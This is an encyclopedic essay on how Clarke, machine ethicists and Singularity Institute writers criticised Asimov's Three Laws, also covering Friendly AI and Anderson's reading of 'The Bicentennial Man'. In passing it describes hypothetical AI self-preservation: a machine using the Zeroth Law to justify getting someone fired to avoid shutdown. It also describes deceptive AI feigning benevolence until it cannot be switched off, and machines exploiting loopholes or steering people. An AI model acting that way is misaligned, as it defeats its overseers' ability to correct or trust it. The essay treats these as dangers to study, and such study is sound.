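# Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics in the critiques of machine ethicists and Friendly AI writers

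## The Three Laws, their known faults and the two groups that criticised them

The Three Laws of Robotics are rules of conduct that the science fiction writer Isaac Asimov (1920–1992) invented for the robots in his stories. The First Law forbids a robot to "injure a human being" or, "through inaction", to "allow a human being to come to harm". The Second Law requires a robot to obey human orders unless they conflict with the First Law. The Third Law requires it to protect its own existence, as long as doing so does not conflict with the First or Second Law. In 1985 Asimov added the Zeroth Law and ranked it above the other three. It forbids a robot to injure humanity as a whole or, through inaction, to let humanity come to harm.

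In the 2000s and early 2010s, two groups of writers on intelligent machines introduced their own proposals by explaining why Asimov's fictional Laws were inadequate. Machine ethicists were academics who wanted to give machines moral principles. Friendly AI writers, most of them connected with a small non-profit called the Singularity Institute, worried about machines far more intelligent than people. Asimov himself had been writing stories about the Laws' faults since the 1940s.

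### Rules written to go wrong

According to Roger Clarke's *Asimov's Laws of Robotics* (1993), Asimov drew up the Laws in 1940, at the age of twenty, with the magazine editor John W. Campbell, and first published them two years later. In the robot stories he grew up on, the robot nearly always destroyed its creator. He wanted his robots to be "machines designed by engineers, not pseudo-men created by blasphemers" (quoted in Waldrop, 1987, *A Question of Responsibility*). Engineers fit dangerous machines with safeguards, so he gave his robots the Laws as theirs.

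A safeguard that always works gives a storyteller little to do, though. Asimov admitted that he had found "just enough ambiguity in the Three Laws to provide the conflicts and uncertainties" he needed, and to his relief he could always think up a new angle on their 61 words. The fictional manufacturer builds the Laws into the circuitry of every robot's "positronic" brain, so robots can hardly ever break them, and the trouble in the stories comes from robots that obey them. Anyone who cites the stories as proof that the Laws fail is therefore citing failures that Asimov deliberately wrote into them.

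The Zeroth Law also came from testing the wording of the Three Laws. In "The Evitable Conflict" (1950), the machines that run the world's economy interpret the First Law as protecting all humanity. The University of Michigan's *Beyond Asimov* treats this as foreshadowing the Zeroth Law, which a robot states outright in Asimov's novel *Robots and Empire* (1985). Strict obedience to the First Law would have obliged the robot to protect one person even at the cost of the species, and it reasons its way to a higher law that no human gave it.

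### A robot that runs in circles

*Runaround* (Asimov, 1942) introduced the Laws and is also the model example of a robot failing while obeying them. Two engineers, Gregory Powell and Mike Donovan, are on the sunward side of Mercury and will die of heat if their failing bank of photo-cells gives out. Donovan sends their robot, Speedy, to fetch selenium for the repair from a pool seventeen miles away. Five hours later Speedy has not come back. Donovan tracks him by radio and finds that he is running round the pool and has made four laps in two hours. When the men ride out to him on two antique robots, he recites Gilbert and Sullivan at them and runs off.

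Powell works out the cause by going through the Laws in order. Each Law sets up a "potential" in the robot's brain, a push of a certain strength, and the robot acts on the balance of the pushes. Speedy is an expensive model, so the manufacturer has strengthened his Third Law. Donovan gave the order offhand, so the push from the Second Law is weak. Volcanic gas seeping out near the pool contains carbon monoxide, which corrodes iron. The danger grows as Speedy gets closer, until at a certain distance the push away from the pool equals the push towards it.

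Some invented numbers make the balance easy to follow. Suppose the casual order pushes Speedy towards the pool with a strength of 12 at every distance. Suppose also that the danger is 10 at the pool and falls by 2 with each mile, and that the strengthened Third Law doubles its effect. The push away from the pool at *d* miles is then 2 × (10 − 2*d*).

| Distance from the pool | Push forward (Second Law) | Push back (Third Law) | Movement |
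|---|---|---|---|
| 3 miles | 12 | 8 | towards the pool |
| 2 miles | 12 | 12 | neither way |
| 1 mile | 12 | 16 | away from the pool |

The two pushes are equal at two miles. Speedy moves in when he is further out and backs off when he is nearer, but nothing stops him from moving sideways, so he can circle the pool at that distance indefinitely. This requires both the casual order and the strengthened Third Law. Under an ordinary Third Law, with the danger counted once, the push back would be at most 10, and a robot would reach the pool even on the casual order. Speedy would reach it on an urgent order with a strength of 25, because his push back never exceeds 20.

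The same figures show why the engineers' first rescue attempt fails. They throw jars of oxalic acid behind Speedy, hoping that the extra carbon monoxide it produces in the heat will drive him out of his circle. If the extra gas adds 4 to the danger everywhere, the balance point moves from two miles to four. Speedy backs away, but returns to his old circle when the gas drifts off. Powell sees that they need something other than the Second and Third Laws to move him. He walks out into sunlight that his suit can withstand for about twenty minutes and calls for help. One of the antique robots responds first, ignoring his order to stay away. Speedy then comes too, because the First Law outweighs the other two, however strongly they apply. Donovan sends Speedy to a different pool with orders to get the selenium no matter what, and has it in 42 minutes.

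The Laws as written do not allow this deadlock. They form a strict ranking in which a robot must put any order, even a casual one, ahead of protecting itself, so Speedy should have run straight into the gas. Asimov got his plot by replacing the ranking with weights, and he kept doing so in later stories. In "Escape!", the robot specialist Susan Calvin weakens the First Law so that a machine can design a spaceship drive that temporarily kills its pilots. In the late novels, the Third Law is stronger on some planets than on Earth.

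If a real engineer kept the ranking between the Laws, a careless remark from any passer-by could send a machine as expensive as a battleship to its destruction, which is presumably why the fictional manufacturer altered the Third Law. A ranking also does not help when both demands fall under the same Law. "Runaround" contains a second failure that no weighting would fix. The men would die without the selenium, so the First Law was at stake from the moment Speedy set out, but Donovan's order mentioned no danger to anyone and Speedy had no other information.

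### Clarke's catalogue of faults

Clarke, a consultant in Canberra, read Asimov's stories as a thought experiment about a design. He wanted to know whether rules could reliably control machines that act partly on their own, and he sorted the difficulties in the stories by type.

Many of the Laws' faults arise from how a robot interprets a word. In "Risk" (1955), someone orders a robot to pull a control bar towards itself "firmly". The robot is far stronger than a person, so it bends the bar and wrecks the mechanism of a spaceship experiment. "Harm" is harder to interpret because it may include hurt feelings. The mind-reading robot of "Liar!" (1941) takes it that way and tells people whatever they want to hear. "Human being" is defined by whoever builds the robot, and a narrow definition removes the First Law's protection from everyone it excludes, without any change to the Law itself. In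 "That Thou Art Mindful of Him" (1974), the definition instead widens to include robots. Robots agree that they must obey those who are fit by mind, character and knowledge to give the order, and one eventually disregards outward shape and recognises its companion robot as a human being, fitter than the others.

A single Law can produce a deadlock by itself. The First Law does so if two people are in equal danger and the robot can save only one. The Second Law does so if two people give contradictory orders of equal force, because the Laws rank nobody above anybody else. Even the robot's owner has no priority, so a stranger can countermand an order the owner has just given. The late novels call the resulting paralysis "roblock" and resolve it by having an advanced robot choose unpredictably between two equally bad options and stick to its choice. Clarke agreed that designers would have to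 program something of the kind, but the Laws themselves do not provide it. The Laws also do not specify how long a robot should collect information before acting, when waiting might reveal a better plan or might cost a life.

The First Law also gives a robot no way to weigh uncertain harms, though almost anything it does near people carries some risk. In "Robbie", Asimov's first robot story, the robot snatches a little girl out of the path of a tractor and knocks all the breath out of her. Everyone would want it to do this, but on a strict reading it has injured a human being. Clarke asked how a robot should compare a likely small harm to one person with an unlikely grave harm to another, and found the stories inconsistent with one another and with the Law's wording. The Law makes no provision at all for cases involving more people, even that of one terrorist who threatens many lives. Asimov's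 robots usually decide such cases by the number of people affected. One story defends this on grounds of speed, since weighing people's talents or usefulness would take a robot so long that it would never act. Deciding by numbers still requires the robot or a programmer to judge who is likely to suffer what, and the decision depends mostly on those estimates rather than on the rule.

The Zeroth Law makes this problem much larger. A human character in *Robots and Empire* objects that nobody can point to an injured humanity the way they can point to an injured person. A robot that must act on guesses about the welfare of the whole species can justify almost any action, and Clarke noticed that the robots of the late novels come to steer people for their own good. In the earlier story "The Evitable Conflict", the machines make deliberate mistakes so that people keep believing they have a role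 to play.

The fault that seems to matter most for real machinery is that a robot can refrain only from harm that it foresees. In one of Clarke's examples, a murderer tells one robot to add a chemical to a glass of milk and another to serve the milk. Both obey because neither knows enough to refuse. A robot without first-aid training might lift an accident victim and break the person's spine. A character in *The Naked Sun* (1957) angrily accuses the roboticists of fraud over this gap, and says an honest First Law would forbid only what a robot does "to its knowledge". With that qualification, the law's protection depends on how well the robot can see, what it knows and how well it can predict.

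Common sense is part of that knowledge. Asimov's household robots tidy away the evidence at a murder scene because nobody told them to leave it alone. Clarke added a case in which an intruder disables a robot security guard by ordering it to wait. The machine follows the words of an instruction but defeats its purpose, a fault that later critics emphasised as literal interpretation.

Trying to repair the Laws by cutting them down is risky. In "Little Lost Robot" (1947), researchers work with brief, fairly harmless doses of radiation, and their robots keep "rescuing" them. Officials obtain robots whose First Law lacks the clause about inaction. Such a robot could drop a heavy weight above someone's head without breaking the First Law, because it would know that it could catch the weight in time. Once the weight was falling, the Law would not require the robot to catch it.

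Clarke wrote out the further laws that Asimov's plots implicitly depend on. A robot may not act unless its actions are subject to the Laws. It may not help to build a robot that is not subject to them. It must carry out the duties its makers programmed it for, and it must obey the robots set over it. His extended list has seven laws. He thought that even these would not always produce the right behaviour, and that the added complexity would worsen the old problems and create new ones.

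He concluded that nobody can "reliably constrain the behavior of robots" by writing rules for them to follow, and that Asimov's stories, taken together, had disproved the idea Asimov started from.

Fiction can't support so strong a claim. Asimov needed malfunctions for his plots, so his stories show little about how often such rules would fail in ordinary use, or whether other rules would fail in the same way. Elsewhere in the article Clarke is more guarded and calls some of the weaknesses "probably inherent in any set of laws". One argument does apply to real machines and doesn't depend on the stories. Rules consist of general words, so a machine following them has to decide which cases the words cover, what will probably happen next and which of two demands matters more. The rules add little to the good conduct of a machine that can do this well, and they won't make a machine safe if it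 can't. Clarke also saw the Laws as possible guidelines for the people who design, test and maintain automated systems, and he spent much of the article's second part on this use. Such guidelines can be vague because people interpret them.

Clarke's article received modest attention from both groups. Wendell Wallach, a leading machine ethicist, and authors at the Singularity Institute later cited it. Susan Leigh Anderson's 2005 paper, *Asimov's "Three Laws of Robotics" and Machine Metaethics*, also criticises the Laws, but Clarke's article is not among its twelve references. She may still have read it. Her objection, which she drew from Asimov's story "The Bicentennial Man", concerned how the Laws let people treat robots, a question that Clarke had barely discussed. She and Clarke both wrote about Asimov's Laws in *Machine Ethics*, the Cambridge collection that she edited with the computer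 scientist Michael Anderson.

### Machine ethics

The name "machine ethics" goes back to Waldrop, a science journalist who meant the Laws as a model. He opened his 1987 article in *AI Magazine* with Asimov's youthful boredom and the text of the Laws. He argued that intelligent machines will embody values whether or not their programmers intend it, and that people should think explicitly about which values. Perhaps, he wrote, they needed "a theory and practice of machine ethics, in the spirit of Asimov's three laws". Kugelmass (2023), in *A Light Introduction to Machine Ethics*, quotes the sentence and treats it as the first statement of the field. The phrase "in the spirit of" allows a reader to admire the ambition to build conduct into a machine and still think that Asimov's three laws are the wrong thing to build in.

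Nearly two decades passed before researchers organised a field around the phrase. In the autumn of 2005 the American Association for Artificial Intelligence held a symposium on machine ethics. According to the biographical note to Anderson and Anderson's article *Robot Be Good*, it was the first international symposium on the subject, and Susan Leigh Anderson, a philosopher, and Michael Anderson helped to organise it. *The status of machine ethics* (Anderson and Anderson, 2007) reports that it brought computer scientists and philosophers together to clarify what the new field was and to compare ways of making an ethical machine. The table of contents (AAAI, 2005) lists nineteen papers and a preface. One paper describes a mobile robot built on utilitarianism, the theory that the right action is the one with the best total consequences. Another proposes robots that reason in deontic logic,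 a formal logic of obligation and permission. A third compares top-down approaches, which start from a stated ethical theory or a list of rules such as the Three Laws, with bottom-up approaches, in which a machine acquires moral conduct from examples, training or something like evolution.

Machine ethicists distinguished their subject from the older field of computer ethics, which deals with how people ought to use machines. If a designer follows a moral principle in building limits into a product, the designer does the ethical thinking, and Anderson classed that as computer ethics. In machine ethics, the machine itself uses a principle to choose among actions, including in new dilemmas. Writers in the field often call such a machine an artificial moral agent. In the Cambridge volume, the philosopher James Moor compares it to a chess program. The machine would represent the situation, identify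 the available actions and assess them by some ethical theory, much as a chess program assesses moves by their prospects of checkmate.

Most of the machines these writers had in mind were simple. The Andersons' introduction to the volume discusses a cash dispenser and a small robot that reminds a patient to take her medicine. In a demonstration video, the robot asks to see her empty pillbox and lectures her on the importance of her pills while a relative watches over the internet, possibly without her knowledge. When she has guests and sends the robot away, it answers, "You don't love me anymore." The Andersons saw paternalism, a probable breach of privacy and a false promise of affection, all in a device with hardly any abilities. The field argued that its work was urgent because machines like this one were already on their way into people's homes. Anderson reported that people who grasped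 what machine ethics was about often replied that Asimov had already supplied an ideal set of rules, so the new discipline needed an answer to that objection if it was to be taken seriously.

### Friendly AI

The Singularity Institute, a non-profit founded in 2000 and later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, was concerned with a different kind of machine. Its central idea came from the mathematician I. J. Good, who proposed in 1965 that machines would one day be clever enough to improve their own intelligence. The improved machines would find further improvements and soon far surpass human intelligence. Good called this process an "intelligence explosion". The institute's writers call the resulting machine a superintelligence, meaning one that far outperforms the best human minds in practically every field.

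Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues (2010), in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a short statement of the Institute's position, did not claim to know when this would happen. They dismissed the robot rebellion of science fiction, much as Asimov had in 1940, but they still feared that a superintelligence would be indifferent to people. It might use the energy and materials that people need to stay alive for some purpose of its own. It might also imitate benevolence until it was too powerful for anyone to switch off. Its makers could then not rely on a rule just because the machine had appeared to obey it in every test.

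As a remedy, they proposed Friendly AI, Eliezer Yudkowsky's term for a very capable AI whose goals are reliably good for people and remain so while it rewrites itself. In their example, Gandhi would refuse a pill that he knew would make him want to kill people, because he does not want people killed. An AI with good goals that could foresee the effects of changing itself should likewise refuse any change that would make those goals worse. On this view, it is a mistake to build a machine with arbitrary goals and then add "an extra conscience module" to hold it back. The Three Laws look very much like that module, since they sit in the positronic brain as checks on whatever else a robot might do. Clarke had also written of a conscience when he wondered whether Asimov's robots would need a high-order controller, "a 'conscience'?", to shut them down before they broke a Law. The Institute had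 campaigned publicly against the Laws in 2004.

Yudkowsky and colleagues also objected to any fixed list of imperatives because human values change and are more complicated than they seem to the people who hold them. An AI programmed with the explicit moral values of 1800 might now be fighting to bring back slavery. They suggested that an AI might instead learn what people value by observing and questioning them, and aim at what people would ask for if they knew more and could think longer. Clarke had already raised the same worry as a maintenance problem. He thought that values built into robots late in the twentieth century would be scattered through the software, where nobody could easily find and replace them, and that a later culture might struggle to win back the right to change them.

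## The Singularity Institute's campaign against the Laws, 2001–2004

Yudkowsky was arguing against the Laws before the Institute existed. In July 1999 a member of a mailing list complained that his flatmate treated them as the definitive way to make an AI benevolent. Yudkowsky (1999), in *Re: benevolent or disinterested AIs*, responded with a reference to his own design document. That November another member, Dan Fabulich, recommended Yudkowsky's arguments against the Laws and said they had convinced him. Finlayson (1999), in *Re: Asimov Laws*, replied that he thought the Laws "well-founded" and saw no reason to leave them out of automatons, though he promised to read the arguments.

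A much fuller case appeared in June 2001. *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) explains in more than two hundred pages how one might design a Friendly AI. It mentions the Laws only occasionally, nearly always as an example of how people go wrong when thinking about the problem.

### The adversarial attitude

In the glossary Yudkowsky calls the Laws "a blatantly anthropomorphic literary device, nothing more" and compares controlling an AI with them to building a starship with the warp drive from *Star Trek*. His technical objection is that decisions come from thoughts, which programmers cannot specify. A programmer can write a line of code that shuts off a motor at a certain temperature, but no comparable line stops a mind from deciding to hurt someone, because that decision depends on everything the mind believes and wants.

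Yudkowsky's main complaint would stand even if engineers solved that problem. He thought the Laws reflected an "adversarial attitude," in which people expect an AI to resent its orders as a human slave would, and so design restraints to stop it from rebelling. He considered this a mistake because human resentment is a product of evolution. Human ancestors lived for millions of years in groups where politics decided who got food and mates, and they evolved emotions for detecting exploitation and overthrowing the chief. He wrote that such complex emotions would no more appear in software by themselves than pizza would start growing on palm trees. When people asked whether AIs would serve their own goals instead of humanity's, he asked where those goals would come from.

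Asimov's "Little Lost Robot" contains the picture Yudkowsky objected to, of a hostile will held down by a rule, although Asimov invented the Laws to get away from stories of robot rebellion. In the story, the robot expert Susan Calvin explains that robots resent domination by their inferiors and that only the First Law keeps them slavish.

Yudkowsky argued that such restraints multiply. If programmers force on an AI a feature that conflicts with the rest of its thinking, the AI will tend to correct the feature as it would any other error, so they add an inhibition to protect it, and then another to protect the inhibition. The AI may also reason its way round the feature, so they have to cut off whole lines of thought. Eventually the programmers see every gain in ability as a threat and come to prefer a stupid machine. Yudkowsky called this the "Adversarial Swamp". He summed up the alternative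 as "If the AI stops wanting to be Friendly, you've already lost", a sentence he repeated throughout the document.

The argument is strongest for the machines Yudkowsky had in mind, which could read and rewrite their own programs. A household robot that cannot alter its software has no way to remove a restraint. A restraint might also catch an error in a machine whose goals are nearly right. One post in the 1999 thread *Re: Asimov Laws* made roughly this point. The writer accepted Yudkowsky's worry about faulty decision-making but still wanted programmers to reinforce the preservation of humanity, and thought the Laws a good model for single, independent robots. In 2001 Yudkowsky allowed for safeguards if the AI could see why they were needed. For instance, a Friendly AI would want protection against radiation flipping a bit in its memory as much as its makers did.

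Yudkowsky was less troubled by literal interpretation. He thought people too often raised the dangers of the djinn in old stories, who twists the wording of a wish out of malice, and the golem, who follows it without understanding and polishes dishes until they are as thin as paper. Someone who decides to cross the street does not worry about accidentally deciding to pave it over, because the person who forms the intention also understands it. Yudkowsky wanted the AI to form the wish itself, for the same reasons a person would, instead of receiving it as an order.

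That shifts the difficulty to conveying human judgement to the AI. He considered an AI that is asked to solve a famous mathematical problem and turns the whole solar system into a computer, killing everyone. He answered that the example alarms people only because they all know this is wrong, and that an AI that fully shared their understanding would know it too. But people can recognise a bad outcome without being able to explain to a programmer how they recognised it, and most of the rest of the document is an attempt to get round this problem.

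### What the Institute proposed to build

Yudkowsky's AI would have Friendliness as its top-level goal and would value an action only to the extent that it expected the action to serve that goal. It might be curious, because curiosity is often useful, but it would place no value on curiosity that led to harm. Like Gandhi with the pill in the Institute's later example, it would have no motive to replace its top-level goal with a worse one.

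Nobody could write down the full content of such a goal. The AI would therefore treat Friendliness as something outside itself that it could be wrong about, and treat what the programmers told it as evidence about Friendliness. If they called an action bad but gave a poor reason, a machine that relied only on that reason would drop the prohibition once it found the flaw. Yudkowsky's AI would suspect that the programmers had a better reason they had failed to put into words, and would look for it. It would also treat its own design as the work of fallible people, and so could correct mistakes they had built into it. He wanted to test the AI in "wisdom tournaments", in which it would have to make the right moral choices even with half its mind shut down, false information in its memory and bugs deliberately added to its code.

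The design even has room for something close to a First Law. An "ethical injunction" is a prohibition without exceptions, which a mind should keep because it is more likely to break the rule by mistake than for good reason. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that killing somebody really is right in one decision out of a million, and that the machine recognises it. Suppose also that faulty reasoning leads it to the same conclusion wrongly once in every thousand decisions. It will then conclude about 1,001 times that it ought to kill, and will be right once. A machine that knew this about itself would do better never to kill, however good its reasons looked.

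Yudkowsky hoped that only human minds would need this protection. Still, the reasoning supports a fear he attributed to admirers of the Laws, that any exception to a ban on killing will one day permit a wrongful killing. An ethical injunction differs from a Law in that the AI understands the reason for it. Yudkowsky wanted features that an AI would restore by itself if somebody deleted them. For a very young AI, he was willing to use an outright restraint, a mechanism that would save and halt the program if its self-improvement suddenly accelerated.

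This design existed only on paper. *What is Friendly AI?*, a short article republished on a site of Ray Kurzweil's writings, also warned against the opposite of the adversarial attitude, the belief that if a machine does not resist, its makers can "specify some arbitrary set of goals and then walk away".

### The film and the website

Yudkowsky also had a political reason to care what people thought of the Laws. He had heard many proposals for compulsory features in AI, and their supporters always called the feature "unbreakable", "absolute" or something similar. If Congress ever regulated AI, he expected it to choose requirements such as "nonoverridable Asimov Laws", because these sounded plausible and officials could enforce them. He thought nobody could legislate for the things that mattered. For example, if a law required well-structured code, programmers who did not understand the idea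 would write code that only looked well structured.

The Institute used the film *I, Robot*, which Twentieth Century Fox was to release on 16 July 2004, as an occasion to address the public. The film takes its title from Asimov's story collection, and in it a central computer concludes from the Laws that it must seize control of humanity to protect it. The Institute's appeal for volunteers, *3 Laws Unsafe* (2004), was circulating by 10 May and announced a website campaign to encourage "critical, technical thinking" about whether the Laws were real solutions. The Institute acknowledged that Asimov had explored the Laws' failures himself and said it hoped to carry on his tradition of "deconstructing" them.

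The site opened the day before the film. In the press release *Singularity Institute Announces "3 Laws Unsafe" Campaign*, Tyler Emerson (2004), the Institute's executive director, promised articles by several authors, weekly polls, a blog about the film and the Laws, a free newsletter, and a reading list on the future of AI, accelerating change, cognitive science and nanotechnology. He said the constraints in the film "appear extremely dangerous and excessively lacking as an approach to moral AI", and contrasted them with the Institute's own "detailed approach", which used "advanced technical research" to create a humane mind. Michael Anissimov, the advocacy director, said that faster computers and better knowledge of the brain would very probably lead to AI at some point, and that the subject needed more considerate thinkers.

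In the release, Emerson called the Laws dangerous without giving a reason. He asked whether they were reasonable and left the answer to the website. The film gave him a chance to reach a general audience, but he also sent the news to people who already followed such subjects. He posted it to SL4 and extropy-chat, mailing lists where futurists discussed superintelligence and related technologies, and at the Foresight Institute, a nanotechnology organisation. The news also reached Physics Forums, where a user called Ontoplankton recommended the articles to anyone who thought the Laws were an obvious solution, and asked for opinions.

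The Finnish blog post *Tuulimyllyt päreiksi* (16 July 2004) names and quotes three of the essayists. Anders Sandberg, a Swedish neuroscientist and futurist, wrote that the site was needed "to remind people that simplicity isn't to be trusted unconditionally" and to show how many possibilities AI ethics could offer. His point about simplicity explains the Laws' popularity better than it shows their faults, since a simple rule can also be a good one.

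Anissimov's essay argued that human goals come from evolution, and that people who decided to discard their original goals would still be deciding on the basis of those goals. If the same is true of machines, an AI's initial goals will guide every later revision, so its makers should worry more about those goals than about the constraints placed around them. The novelist Greg Bear brought up the Ten Commandments. They are an apt comparison to the Laws, since the commandment against killing has needed centuries of commentary on war, execution and self-defence.

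### Four charges against the Laws

A shorter attack, *Asimov Laws* (2004), was already circulating in May. It calls the Laws "far too simplistic, open to varying interpretations, anthropocentrically biased, and adversarial". The text reads like a glossary entry, and the blog that reposted it credits only a website called Accelerating Future. Anissimov ran a site of that name, so he is probably the author.

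He gave an argument only for the charge that the Laws are too simple. People find words such as "harm" and "human" basic because their minds apply them without effort. A machine lacks that ability, so its makers would have to supply a vast amount of hidden complexity before it could follow the Laws even approximately. This is a good argument for treating the Laws' brevity as a warning sign rather than a merit. It also gives some support to the charge about interpretation, for which he offered no example, though Asimov's stories contain many.

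The charge that the Laws are centred on people is unclear. It might mean that the Laws protect only humans, or that they treat a robot as a kind of human. The author came closest to explaining it when he said that the Laws wrongly assume AIs can never become independent moral agents, let alone kinder ones than people. The Laws don't clearly assume this, since Asimov's robots reason their way to the Zeroth Law, which takes some moral independence. The author also claimed that the Laws assume AIs will always be mechanical "in appearance and in thought", but their wording doesn't require that either.

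His only comment on the adversarial charge was that the Laws treat making a friendly AI like coercing a human into friendliness. He did not give the reasoning, which was in Yudkowsky's book-length document. Yudkowsky had written there of an "artificially maintained 'slave mentality'". Yudkowsky saw this mainly as an engineering mistake, whereas Susan Leigh Anderson later objected to the Laws because they wrong the robot.

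### Objections on extropy-chat

News of the planned campaign reached extropy-chat on 10 May, and two members discussed whether the wording of the Laws would keep its intended meaning. Mike Lorrey argued that definitions change over time, because programming languages revise their commands much as legal dictionaries add new meanings. Hardly anyone can read the machine code that a computer runs, he said, so programmers cannot be sure it still does what they intended. An AI might also decide that it had become too intelligent to count as a robot. It would then have "become a God", and the Laws would no longer apply to it.

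Tymes (2004), in *"3 Laws Unsafe" by the Singularity Institute*, disagreed with the comparison to programming languages. Their core commands stay the same for decades, but Asimov wrote the Laws in English, which changes, so any translation into code could capture their meaning only at one moment. To prevent a machine from escaping the rule by defining itself as something other than a robot, Tymes proposed replacing "a robot" with "this unit", so that the rule would apply however the machine classified itself. The new wording would also cover robots that the machine built, because any harm they did would count as harm the first machine had done indirectly.

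The repair works for "robot" because a machine can identify itself without a definition. It doesn't work for "harm" or "human being", as Tymes admitted in a parenthesis. He saw a worse problem in the Zeroth Law. An AI might believe that deactivating it would be one of the greatest possible harms to humanity. It could then justify acting preemptively against anyone who might try to switch it off, perhaps by getting the person fired from an influential position. The AI would be using the highest law to justify self-protection, which Asimov had ranked last.

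### Hibbard on judges, and on the Institute

Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, rejected both the Laws and the Institute's plan to replace them. In an undated slide, *Asimov's Laws in 1942*, he notes that the Laws had already needed amending to deal with conflicts between people. He adds that laws are "inevitably ambiguous and require judges" and that nobody should want "a super-intelligent lawyer looking for loopholes".

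Human societies can live with ambiguous laws because courts settle disputes over their meaning, and no one involved is vastly cleverer than the rest. A robot in the middle of an action has no court to consult, so it has to interpret the Laws itself. If people try to judge its actions afterwards, a superintelligent machine can out-argue them. The Institute's Luke Muehlhauser and Louie Helm made a fuller argument about circumvention in 2012.

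Hibbard did want laws for the people who build such machines, which courts could interpret in the ordinary way. The lack of such laws was his first complaint about the Institute. His *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI* (2003) argued that the most powerful AIs would run on five-billion-dollar computers owned by corporations and governments. Whatever the researchers wanted, corporations would build their machines to value profit, and governments would build theirs to value political or military power. Hibbard argued that only a broad public movement could force these owners to protect everyone's interests, through regulation and an agency to monitor AI development.

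The next day Yudkowsky (2003) replied point by point in *Re: SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis*. He wrote that few people want to destroy the world and that "the problem is people doing it by accident". He argued that a company that tried to build a superintelligence devoted to profit would fail to get what it asked for and might kill everyone, including its owners. Anyone skilled enough to give an AI a chosen set of values could as easily give it values representative of humanity, so there was nothing worth fighting over. He thought Hibbard pictured AIs as tools that would spread gradually through society, with values that officials could inspect. If that were right, Yudkowsky might treat the matter as ordinary politics, but he expected one machine to improve itself very quickly.

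Yudkowsky's answer depends on the claim that anyone able to build a powerful AI that reliably served its owners would also be wise enough to make it serve everyone. He gave no proof of this, and a skilled builder may not be generous. Hibbard did not explain how an agency would recognise a safe design when the researchers could not specify one.

Hibbard also complained that the Institute's guidelines depended on undefined words, such as "valid", "good" and "mistaken", which wealthy organisations could define to suit themselves. The Institute made the same charge of ambiguity against Asimov a year later. Yudkowsky largely accepted Hibbard's criticism. He wrote that his 2001 document was "confessedly incomplete" and that a working theory would have to describe everything in terms of things that physically exist, information the AI can receive and computations it can perform. He found it alarming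 that he could not yet do this. He hoped an AI could discover what words like "good" ought to mean, which Asimov's robots were never designed to do, but in 2003 he had no finished method for it. Emerson's press release contrasted the Laws with the Institute's "detailed approach" without mentioning this gap. By then Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, which he joked would be out of date by late June, had revised the Institute's account of what Friendliness should achieve.

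Hibbard made two further criticisms about learning. The Institute's definition of Friendliness required an AI to know most humans well enough to separate what they all share from what varies between them. Hibbard said only a superintelligence could do that, and asked what would guide the machine until then. Yudkowsky answered that a young AI should not act in the real world at all, but that if it had to, it should do as its programmers said, perhaps with a veto of its own. He conceded that the theory would be unfinished until it specified how to teach the AI. The two also disagreed about the basis of intelligence, and did not settle the question. Hibbard held that it was reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards. Yudkowsky held that it was Bayesian reasoning, the updating of probabilities on evidence, and said reinforcement could be derived from that.

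In a comment appended to his critique, Hibbard accused the Institute of contempt for the democratic process and compared it to the Marxists he had argued with in the 1960s and 1970s. He set out his own alternative in *The Ethics and Politics of Super-Intelligent Machines* (2005), a paper submitted to that year's symposium on machine ethics. He proposed machines that learn to value the long-term life satisfaction of all humans, with most weight on the least happy. Critics had objected online that a machine rewarded for expressions of happiness would manufacture huge numbers of smiling dolls. Hibbard thought it absurd that a superintelligent machine would be worse than people at telling a person from a doll. But a machine that can tell the difference could still make dolls if it is rewarded for making them.

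Hibbard also wrote that the social contract should provide for the happiness of such machines, but that all they ought to need is "the fulfillment of serving humans well".

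## Susan Leigh Anderson's argument from "The Bicentennial Man", 2005–2011

In a paper for the same 2005 symposium as Hibbard's, Anderson read Asimov's "The Bicentennial Man" (1976) as his own rejection of the Three Laws. The story's hero, Andrew, is a robot who wants more than to serve people. Anderson mainly objected that the Laws would wrong a machine, whereas Clarke and the Singularity Institute had mostly asked whether the Laws would control one.

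### Andrew and the bullies

Asimov told Anderson that he had written the story for a United States bicentennial collection that was never published. She read it as partly about American history, above all African Americans' struggle for freedom and acceptance.

Andrew, an early experimental robot, works as a servant for the Martin family. He carves a wooden pendant for the youngest daughter, Little Miss, and shows such talent that the Martins give him books on furniture design. Little Miss helps him win the right to the money he earns, and then his freedom. In court, the opposing lawyer objects that "freedom" has no meaning for a robot. The judge rules that nobody may deny freedom to an object whose mind can grasp the idea and want it. Andrew still obeys the Laws after the ruling, which does not alter his brain.

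Shortly after he starts wearing clothes, Andrew meets some bullies on his way to the library. They order him to undress and then to take himself apart. The Second Law requires him to obey even a stranger who means him harm, and it outranks his duty to protect himself. He can't fight the bullies off either, because he might hurt one of them, which the First Law forbids. He lies on the ground and quivers until Little Miss's son rescues him. The son explains that people have an irrational fear of a robot that thinks for itself and may outlive them, even one that follows the Three Laws.

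Andrew later replaces his metal body with an android one and finally arranges for his brain to fail slowly, as a human brain does. He argues that the Third Law permits this because his hopes matter more to his life than his body does. People accept him as human only as he dies, two hundred years after he was made.

Anderson thought readers finish the story convinced that it was wrong to force the Laws on Andrew. She also noticed that he behaves better than most of the people he meets, and concluded from this that building the right principles into machines might do a great deal of good.

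### If the machine has moral standing

A being has moral standing if its interests count in their own right. Anderson argued that the Laws are unacceptable whether or not a machine has moral standing. She needed an argument for both cases because she expected people to find it very hard to tell whether a machine they had built had that standing.

Anderson argued that if a machine has moral standing, the Laws wrongly make it a slave. To show that a machine could have such standing, she measured Andrew against the tests that philosophers had proposed. The utilitarian Jeremy Bentham proposed the capacity to suffer. He rejected reason and speech because a grown horse or dog has more of both than a newborn baby. Immanuel Kant required self-consciousness. Michael Tooley held that a being can have a right to something only if it is capable of an interest in it, which is close to the test that Andrew's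 judge applies. Tibor Machan restricted rights to those whom others expect to behave morally, and concluded that only humans have them. Anderson answered that young children have rights although nobody expects them to behave morally.

Mary Anne Warren combined most of these tests. She argued that what matters is being a person, which differs from being human, and listed six marks of a person. The story includes details relevant to each.

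| Warren's mark | Andrew in the story |
|---|---|
| Sentience | He says that woodwork makes the circuits of his brain "flow more easily", and he quivers before the bullies |
| Emotionality | He shows very little until he whispers "Little Miss" as he dies |
| Reason | He finds a reading of the Third Law that lets him choose death |
| Communication | He speaks for himself in court |
| Self-awareness | He reminds a robot surgeon, who may not damage humans, that he too is a robot |
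| Moral agency | He follows the Laws in inventive ways, as if he could have done otherwise |

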